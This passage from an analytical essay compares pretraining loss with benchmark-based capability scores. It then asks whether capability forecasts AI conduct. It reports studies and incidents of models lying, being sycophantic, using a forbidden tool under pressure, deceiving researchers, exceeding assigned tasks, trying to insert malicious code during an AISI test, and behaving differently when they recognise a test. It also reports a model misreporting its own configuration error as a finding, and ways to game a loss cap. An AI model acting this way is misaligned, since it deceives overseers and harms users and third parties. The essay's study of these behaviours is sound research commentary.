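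Techkoll also describes a December 2026 METR note in which Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest an explanation. They hypothesize that models differ in a second factor, how effectively they use extra output tokens. A base model tested on unseen code has to give its probabilities immediately, while a reasoning model taking a benchmark can first write thousands of tokens, try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Training that helps the model use these tokens better can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between the two factors, and both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly.

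For the ECI to keep rising steadily when loss began to fall faster, the gains from better use of tokens would have had to slow at the same time, which would take some luck. If each fall of 0.01 in loss adds one ECI point, and the ECI rises by a steady 16.6 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the best models, then before February 2026 falling loss would have contributed 2.2 points a year and better use of tokens the other 14.4. Afterwards, falling loss would have contributed 15.6 points a year, leaving only one point from better use of tokens. If a fall of 0.01 adds only half a point, the contribution from better use of tokens drops from 15.5 points a year to 8.8, which is more plausible. A company could produce a slowdown of that kind by moving staff and computing from RL to pretraining.

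The hypothesis predicts that OpenAI's capability scores should show a clear break in 2026 if models have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Researchers can check this prediction, and without such a test they could adjust the second factor to fit any result. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers some support. It found that a lower loss improves reasoning without a chain of thought, while RL can increase models' control over what they write in their chain of thought. The METR note is an early research update, a type of publication that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

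Changes in training may explain why each break happened when it did. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In early 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once, and then had plenty of spare computing power for larger runs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, gives a similar account of the ECI, in which OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, and Anthropic did so later.

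Both accounts are alternatives to the idea that AI tools have begun to speed up AI research. The difference matters for forecasts because gains from catching up on a backlog end once the backlog is cleared, while gains from research that speeds itself up might continue. METR's look at Anthropic's loss curve gives gw some support. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. Neither account conflicts with METR's two factors. If pretraining and RL raise scores in different ways, companies that adopt them at different times will have breaks at different times.

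### Different tokens and different text

Some of the disagreement could come from how companies measure loss. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities for the page add up to 240. If one model's tokenizer splits the page into 300 tokens and the other's splits it into 400, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Anthropic's models would therefore appear much closer to any fixed limit.

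The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer that arrived with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer used 3 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.94 with no change in the quality of the predictions. That difference equals more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate, so the tokenizer change could account for part of the flat stretch. The later fall, from 0.90 to 0.76, is much too large for an error of this size to explain. A new tokenizer would have to split the code into 18 per cent more tokens to produce it.

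A simple answer to this objection is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made this kind of correction. The choice of text is harder to fix, because Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's. A shared test set could leak into someone's training data. An outside evaluator could keep the test set secret, but would need access to every company's base models.

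The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two doubts about OpenAI's curve. Its shape may be an artefact of measurement, and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on everything else. Ivanov's data is relevant to the second doubt. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using three datasets of each, all newer than the models' training data. The three kinds of loss correlated strongly, and the main result was about the same whichever was used. OpenAI's models could still be different, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out dataset is small.

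In Regnault's terms, each type of instrument is reasonably consistent with itself. Losses on different kinds of text largely agree, as the air thermometers did, and two separate capability indexes both show nothing unusual in early 2026. The two types disagree with each other, although a lower loss tends to go with a higher ECI. Measurement problems probably add error to both, but the most likely explanation for the disagreement is that they measure two related but different things.

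### A measure that becomes a limit

A measure that predicts well may stop doing so once somebody tries to control it, as the economist Charles Goodhart observed about monetary policy in 1975. Kaplan's main worry about a limit on loss is of this kind. Companies that can't improve pretraining would scale up RL instead, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Their next models might then jump well past the old limit as soon as it was lifted.

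Ivanov's estimate gives a rough size for the first problem. If downloadable models improve about half as fast at a fixed loss, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to that situation or to the leading companies. Supporters of a cap can reply that half speed is still a considerable slowdown, and Ivanov accepts that it might even be the right one.

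Companies could also make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious method would be to have the model reserve 6 per cent of its probability for a meaningless token that never occurs. Every correct token would then get 94 per cent of its former probability, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.94, or 0.06. A model with a loss of 0.70 would be recorded at 0.76, and its users would notice no difference if the software discarded the token.

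An inspector who could examine the model would easily catch that trick. The inspector would find it harder to object if a company left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and taught them in a later stage, after recording the loss. Any limit would have to define where pretraining ends, and companies would have a reason to argue about that definition.

Pachocki's proposal partly defends against most of these problems because it includes measurements other than loss. A benchmark index, for example, could catch gains from RL, and gaming the loss alone would achieve less. The proposal is weaker on verification. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays provide for no outside checks, whereas Kaplan's reply suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Don't Worry About the Vase still calls for every leading developer to publish its losses, arguing that the trend within one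 company's models is informative even when nobody can compare the companies.

Even an honestly reported, standardised loss would be of limited use to someone planning for a particular task. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them today.

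## Tasks outside the benchmark record

A company that wants a model to check insurance claims probably won't find a benchmark for that job. It has to infer the model's performance from its scores on other tasks. Benchmarks are far from a random sample of the tasks that people give to models, so the high correlations among benchmark scores might not extend to checking insurance claims.

### What a sample of tasks can support

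The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues worked out the statistics of generalizing from tested tasks to untested ones in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Their generalizability theory requires a tester to first define the "universe" of tasks that the score should represent. The same score can be very reliable for one universe and unreliable for another.

Suppose models' logits vary with overall ability (a variance of 4), each model's strengths on particular kinds of task (1), and its luck with individual tasks (4). A tester gives every model 20 tasks of each of five kinds, such as mathematics and coding. If the average score is used to predict performance on more tasks of those same five kinds, its reliability is 0.99, because the luck mostly cancels out over 100 tasks.

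Now the company wants to forecast a sixth kind of task. Only overall ability carries over, so the average score correlates with true performance on the new kind at

4/√(4.24 × 5) = 0.87

Here 4.24 is the variance of the average scores (4 + 1/5 + 4/100), and 5 is the variance of performance on the new kind of task (4 + 1). Someone who chose whichever of two models had the higher average would pick the better one for the new task about 84 per cent of the time.

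But buyers usually compare models of similar strength. If overall ability has a variance of only 0.25, the average still has a reliability of 0.92 for the five familiar kinds of task, but its correlation with performance on the sixth falls to 0.32. A buyer choosing between two models by their averages would pick the better one for the sixth kind only 60 per cent of the time. Unlimited extra tasks of the same five kinds would raise the correlation only to 0.33.

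Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that all six kinds are random draws from one universe of tasks. The theory can't be used to calculate a number for a kind of task that benchmark designers tend to avoid.

### How tasks get into the record

Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. A mathematics problem has one answer and a software repair has automatic tests, but somebody has to read and judge a research plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. Benchmarks of paid work have a similar limitation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three of them and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. In practice, an insurance claim may arrive with a page missing,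 and the clerk has to notice and decide whom to ask.

Developers also train for the skills that prominent benchmarks measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described targeted training for professional environments and reported a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is useful to people who want a model to operate a computer, but it is weaker evidence about skills that received no such training.

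Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, extended GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, with new tasks. It lists these percentages for five models:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
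| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

The general drop in scores might only mean that Mercor's tasks are harder. The change in order is more interesting, since Fable 5 has the lowest public score but the highest score on Mercor's version. This could be because the other four models trained more on tasks like the public ones, or because Mercor's tasks happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that public benchmarks are inadequate.

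Another kind of selection makes models look worse than they are. Testers drop tasks that no longer separate the leading models. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates such chart-making in its daily work, but the task no longer counts towards any model's score. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when top models do badly on them.

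Even without these biases, designers would disagree about which tasks a benchmark should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* against choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for an investor in AI companies, but a town council would want different fields.

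A model can lead on many benchmarks and still fail nearly everything in a different set of tasks. Epoch AI notes that Google launched Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects such as floor plans and animations, placing it behind much older systems. The index has 240 projects, so Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on three, while an older system that scored 2.5 per cent succeeded on six. Chance could easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro ranked lower, but not why it failed the other 237 projects.

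Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges found Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. These models also had stronger scaffolds than the earlier ones, which accounts for some of the rise.

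### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to have AI agents do his job, and they failed every task. Epoch AI then expanded the exercise, and in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a round in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the planning of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

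People graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, both meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, since they may have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

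The November round directly tested the general score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared two models that roughly tie at the top of the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

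The gap is stronger evidence if it comes from more tasks. If there were again 11, and Fable's lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 per cent interval for its average lead would run from about 0 to 34 points. Tasks from the same area probably favour the same model, which would widen the interval. A second set of graders who didn't know which model had produced which file would also help, because judgements of graphic design and research planning depend partly on taste.

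A small difference in ECI could also produce much of the gap between 82 and 65 per cent, which is 0.9 in logits. A lead of four ECI points would be enough if Epoch AI's tasks separated models as sharply as ARC-AGI does, but it would take eleven points if they separated models only as sharply as WeirdML does. Nobody has estimated how sharply Epoch AI's tasks separate models.

Still, the result fits the lasting difference between developers, in which Claude models do better at long tasks with tools than their general scores predict. GDPx gives the opposite order and puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weakness in software engineering. Lee found a similar weakness in its predecessor. The two results are compatible because a chip designer and a research group need different work done. A tie on the ECI would have been a poor reason for either of them to treat the two models as interchangeable.

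The general score was a better guide to the coarser comparison in October. The two leading models were both near the top of the ECI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, score lower on the index and struggled even with well-defined tasks.

### Simple tests from psychology

Tests of basic mental skills are another way to leave the usual benchmarks behind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* begins with the single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 10 common benchmarks and 156 models. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper then gives ten models a new benchmark, NeuroCognition, made from three tests that psychologists use on people:

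- In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern.
- In the spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that it should know are empty.
- In the Wisconsin card test, it sorts cards by a rule that it has to discover and that changes without warning.

The overall NeuroCognition score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This supports the general score, though with ten models the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97. The picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average, so using the general score to forecast results on that test would have been little better than guessing. Averaging over several tests hides both this kind of failure and the effect of luck on individual results.

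The paper interprets the exception as a sign of abstract visual reasoning, which standard benchmarks often miss. Scores on the same test correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. Poor image processing is another plausible explanation. Models did worse on all three tests when the tests involved pictures, and in one comparison GPT-5's score on the spatial test rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the image. People in the study did about equally well on that test with text and with pictures.

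The researchers also switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on Raven's matrices, because both had used up their output limits while reasoning. Changing the conditions for two of the ten models could shift the correlation a great deal. With so few models, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

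### Looking for an unusual task

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but under the second rule, emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

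Benchmark scores have a similar problem, because they fit both the rule that models with higher general scores do better on all tasks and the narrower rule that they do better on all tasks that developers train for. Goodman's answer was to trust terms like "green", which have a long record of successful forecasts, over terms like "grue", which have none. General scores have a respectable record too, but nearly all of it comes from benchmarks that developers could have trained for, so it supports both rules. The narrower rule is also much less contrived than "grue", because developers spend heavily on specialised data.

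Burnham proposes looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions models have not seen. If its scores correlate with the general dimension, that would support the broader rule. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. A game that few people play may still have long rule discussions online. A new task can also consist entirely of familiar parts.

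Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) comes close to the proposed test. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the benchmark takes people two to four hours and needs little spatial reasoning. Models were given the rulebook, the cards and the map, then played 10 or 30 times. They were told that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they could use the earlier ones to experiment.

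The models hardly improved with practice. An experienced player completed about 20 of the 21 objectives, and all the models completed far fewer. Their main weakness was managing "fatigue", the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert can make a day last about 15 rounds, while with random play it lasts about 5.3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed 7.7. With a strategy guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and Epoch AI later reported a larger gain from a more detailed guide.

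Epoch AI interprets this as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they trained on. But low scores alone don't count against a general ability, because the ECI formula allows a benchmark to be very hard for every model. The relevant test is whether scores rise with the ECI. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did modestly better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which fits the broader rule, though GPT-5.2 may be about as good as GPT-5.5. However, Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than Opus 4.1, even though the choice of deck can double the maximum score. Epoch AI did not report a correlation with the ECI, and a single game would be weak evidence for one.

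Results are very different for a better-known card game, Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling with it to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, so models know a lot about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on this year's sequel, where GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of games at the hardest setting, compared with 17 per cent in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but prior knowledge of the original's details clearly doesn't explain all of the success. The sequel still closely resembles the original, so it tests transfer between similar games. Running the same models on Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers would be more informative than comparing results from different generations of models.

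A stronger version of Burnham's test would use several unrelated tasks and many models, weak and strong. With 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to distinguish good from mediocre transfer. With 50 models, the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.82. The designers would also have to keep the tasks secret until they had tested every model, because developers can train for a task once it becomes popular.

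### Abilities that appear before their tests

When every model fails a task, the general score is of little help in predicting when one will succeed. Suppose the best model solves none of 100 problems. Its true success rate is then probably below 3 per cent, a logit of about −3.5. If success rises with ECI as steeply as it does on ARC-AGI, a score of 50 per cent is at least 17 ECI points away, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. If it rises as slowly as on WeirdML, the distance is at least 43 points, or more than two and a half years. The zeros are consistent with either slope.

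A measured trend can mislead forecasters too. *Think Fast* estimated how long a task models can do without a chain of thought, measured by the time it takes a person. From data up to April 2026, it gave a median forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later the same year, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure for GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model scored close to the maximum on the tests, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

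METR's researchers would also expect that jump if the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss had improved models' ability to think without writing anything down. One model isn't enough to confirm the timing, but the result suggests that loss may carry information about an ability that the ECI, which lets models write at length, doesn't isolate.

Pachocki goes further and expects lower loss to bring abilities that he can't yet name. Yudkowsky objects in Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss. His objection has some force, because Pachocki's list matches losses to abilities that had already appeared. Anyone can match a falling curve to a series of breakthroughs afterwards, and a different curve, such as spending on computers, would match them too.

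Loss could affect abilities even if Yudkowsky's objection is right. Similarly, a geologist may know that stress is building along a fault without knowing which buildings an earthquake will damage. But the geologist has records of many earthquakes, whereas OpenAI has published one series of 13 models. And "something new will appear" is a safe forecast whatever happens to loss, because the field produces new abilities every few months.

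Equal falls in loss might also have unequal effects. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows how predictable text ultimately is, and that small improvements may matter more as models approach the limit. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.40, the same fall would remove 17 per cent.

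Forecasters could settle part of the dispute by making predictions before the next models are released. They could list a few hundred tasks that current models fail and state the probability that a model with a loss of 0.70 will succeed at each one. They could then make a second set of forecasts from the ECI and a third from the release date alone. If the forecasts based on loss were the most accurate, Pachocki would have a much stronger case, at least for the abilities the list covered.

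Epoch AI, discussing the board game Earthborne Rangers, also raises the concern that a model able to learn from experience might acquire a dangerous ability after its developer has finished testing it. Models have shown little sign of such learning in the game so far, but a general score calculated on release day would not reflect it if it occurred.

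## Whether capability scores forecast conduct

A model that can check an insurance claim correctly may still approve a doubtful one because a manager is in a hurry. A general score estimates ability, but conduct also depends on propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Propensity varies with the model's training, its instructions and the situation.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) separates ability from propensity with a standard problem from game theory. An adviser knows a number and would like the listener to believe a different one. Theory predicts that the adviser will be vague, revealing only which range the number falls in. When told how many ranges to use, the strongest of eight models chose exactly the right ones in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, while models that don't reason before answering never did. Without that hint, the models added a fixed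 amount to the number, which a listener can easily subtract, even though the stronger ones were capable of strategic vagueness. But being vague would have left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show what these models would do when it would help.

Ability and propensity multiply:

rate of harmful acts = chance the model is able × chance it acts when able

If a model can carry out a certain fraud on 20 per cent of occasions and does so on half of those, it commits the fraud 10 per cent of the time. If its successor can do so on 90 per cent of occasions but acts on only a fifth of them, the rate rises to 18 per cent, even though the successor is much less inclined to cheat. A general capability score helps to forecast the ability, but researchers have to check across many models whether it also helps to forecast the inclination.

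### Safety tests that mostly measured ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early check of this kind in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ability benchmarks, which captured 71 per cent of the variance. They then ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and correlated these rankings with the ranking by capability.

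| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Coping with altered or deliberately tricky text | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias | −0.37 to 0.33 |
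| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.88 to −0.81 |

The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so several of these safety tests tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary ability benchmark does. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model had become more honest. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they estimate that about half of the benchmarks they examined allow it.

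A safety test can end up measuring ability because of the formula used to score it. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If one model gives 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, and another gives 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other (lower is better). Across chat models, Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

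The strongest correlations in the table, both positive and negative, come mainly from tests of what models know or can work out. The weapons result is negative only because the test gives higher scores to models that know less, so the capability score forecasts hazardous knowledge very well. Correlations for tests of conduct are mostly weaker, but some are not negligible, and a correlation of −0.67 is as useful for forecasting as one of 0.67.

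With 26 models, the 95 per cent interval for that sycophancy figure runs from about −0.84 to −0.38, so the relationship was probably real in this sample. For the weakest of the jailbreak results, −0.28, the interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.12. The more capable models also tended to be newer, and developers had changed their safety training between older and newer models. The correlations therefore partly reflect developers' practices in 2023 and 2024, and may not hold for the models of 2026.

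### Honesty, sycophancy and broken rules

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a two-step test to tell lies from mistakes. They first put models in situations where a falsehood about some fact would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked about the same fact neutrally, several times, to see whether the model gave a consistent answer. The first reply counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

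Some of that decline in honesty may come from the scoring. By this definition, a model can't lie on a question unless it has a consistent neutral answer to it, and weak models probably have fewer consistent answers. Suppose a weak model has them for 50 per cent of the questions and a strong one for 90 per cent, and each lies on 40 per cent of those questions. Their recorded lying rates will be 20 and 36 per cent, so the strong model would look much less honest even though both are equally prone to lie.

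*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which tested models for use by the Dutch government, found a weak positive trend between factual accuracy and honesty. Yet GPT-5 was the most accurate model and the least honest, scoring 0.14 on honesty compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o. Mistral's newer models also scored about half as high on honesty as its older small model.

Results on whether stronger models are more sycophantic are mixed. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave 11 models false theorems and counted how often they "proved" them. Stronger models did this less, with a correlation of −0.68 between strength and sycophancy. The 2024 table has almost the same correlation, but it scored the avoidance of sycophancy, so its stronger models were more sycophantic. A model needs no special skill to repeat a user's opinion, but it has to be good at mathematics to notice that a plausible theorem is false.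 A weak model that "proves" one may have missed the error rather than deferred to the user.

The same problem probably affects *SycoPhantasy* (2026), in which small image models judged how well descriptions fitted pictures of fantasy characters. Sycophancy fell steeply with model size (a correlation of −0.96), but the reported p-value implies that only six models were tested, and the larger ones may simply have seen the pictures better. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in the prompt changed models' answers. The largest model was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters varied widely. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), o3, a reasoning model, gave in to false claims 18 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

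A cleaner test gives models a choice that takes no extra skill. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models two tools that were supposed to do the same job, and forbade one of them. The permitted tool always returned an error, while increasingly senior staff sent messages demanding results. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 47 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 10.5 per cent for o3 to 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate had a correlation of about 0.10 with a model's Chatbot Arena rating, so general capability was almost no help in forecasting which models would break the rule. Knowledge of the rule didn't help either, because when asked directly, the models answered more than 99 per cent of the time that they weren't allowed to use the tool.

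*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had 12 models run simulated businesses and email one another. Models that made more money when working alone were about as likely as the others to send deceptive or otherwise improper messages (a correlation of −0.07). With only 12 models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.52, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

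The kind of misconduct can change even when the overall rate stays stable. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared reasoning models with their standard versions and found that the reasoning models showed much less strategic deception but far more open rule-breaking, at around 80 per cent. An overseer would need different safeguards for deception and open rule-breaking.

### Developers and their training methods

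A model's developer is often a better guide to its conduct than its capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o lied at almost the same rate in the honesty test (43.5 and 44.5 per cent), although GPT-4.5's ECI is nine points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ECI is close to GPT-4o's, lied 33.4 per cent of the time.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared capability with a measure of misalignment in 40 models. The correlation was −0.45 among the first 21 models, 0.07 among the 19 added later, and −0.16 across all 40, which would account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in rank. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged −0.14. After adjusting for capability, the developer still had an effect size of 0.34 on misalignment and 0.57 on resistance to jailbreaks, on a scale where 1 would mean the developer explained everything.

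These effect sizes would be above zero even if the developer made no difference, because averages over each company's few models differ by luck. With 40 models from eight developers, for example, the usual formula for ranked data would give about 0.18 by chance. The misalignment figure is less impressive against that baseline, but the jailbreak figure is still large.

Developers make many decisions when they build a model, so knowing who developed it isn't enough to tell which decisions affect its conduct. Post-training is probably one of them. DeepSeek built V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base model, yet V3 lied in 53.5 per cent of the honesty tests and R1 in 42.9 per cent.

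Capability can also change how strongly training affects conduct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on deliberately insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Conduct worsened more in larger models (a correlation of 0.67) and barely changed in the smallest. Most of that correlation came from the very few models with over 200 billion parameters. If good training also affects larger models more, greater capability would move conduct further in whichever direction the developer chose. Across developers with different methods, those effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero between capability and good conduct.

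Instructions and circumstances also affect conduct. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's wishes, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models reacted more to conflicting goals, though this varied a lot from model to model. Adding irrelevant text to the scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and hardly changed how Google's behaved.

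Renaming a tool can affect conduct more than changing the model. In the test with the forbidden tool, Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings about it unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini then used it in 59.3 per cent of scenarios, up from 15.8 per cent, which is a nearly eightfold increase in the odds. A forecast of conduct therefore has to specify the situation at least as carefully as the model.

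### A cancelled model and a replayed attack

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Instead, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

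This is a good counterexample to the idea that conduct improves automatically with capability. It can't establish that greater capability makes conduct worse, because GPT-6.1 also differed from its predecessor in training, and one pair of models isn't enough to separate the two causes. The later release of GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI could improve conduct without giving up on stronger models. But a release standard is pass-or-fail, so meeting it doesn't show how much better GPT-6.2 behaves.

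Retraining before release also distorts the public record. Suppose four successive models would misbehave 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent of the time, but the company retrains any model above 5 per cent until its rate falls to 4. Outsiders will see rates of 2, 4, 4 and 4 per cent. Correlations between capability and conduct among released models will then understate how much conduct would have worsened without retraining, and they will poorly predict the conduct of models from a company that skips it.

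The other case began with a security test in July 2026. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters against cyber misuse. In the worst incident, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

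*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replays of the scenario with several Claude models. Newer models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. The attack rates alone can't show whether training made these models better behaved or they behaved better because they recognised the test. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks, so for that model, at least, a belief that nobody would be hurt does not obviously explain them. AISI could not say whether the models in the original incident knew they were acting in the real world, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

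### When a model recognises the test

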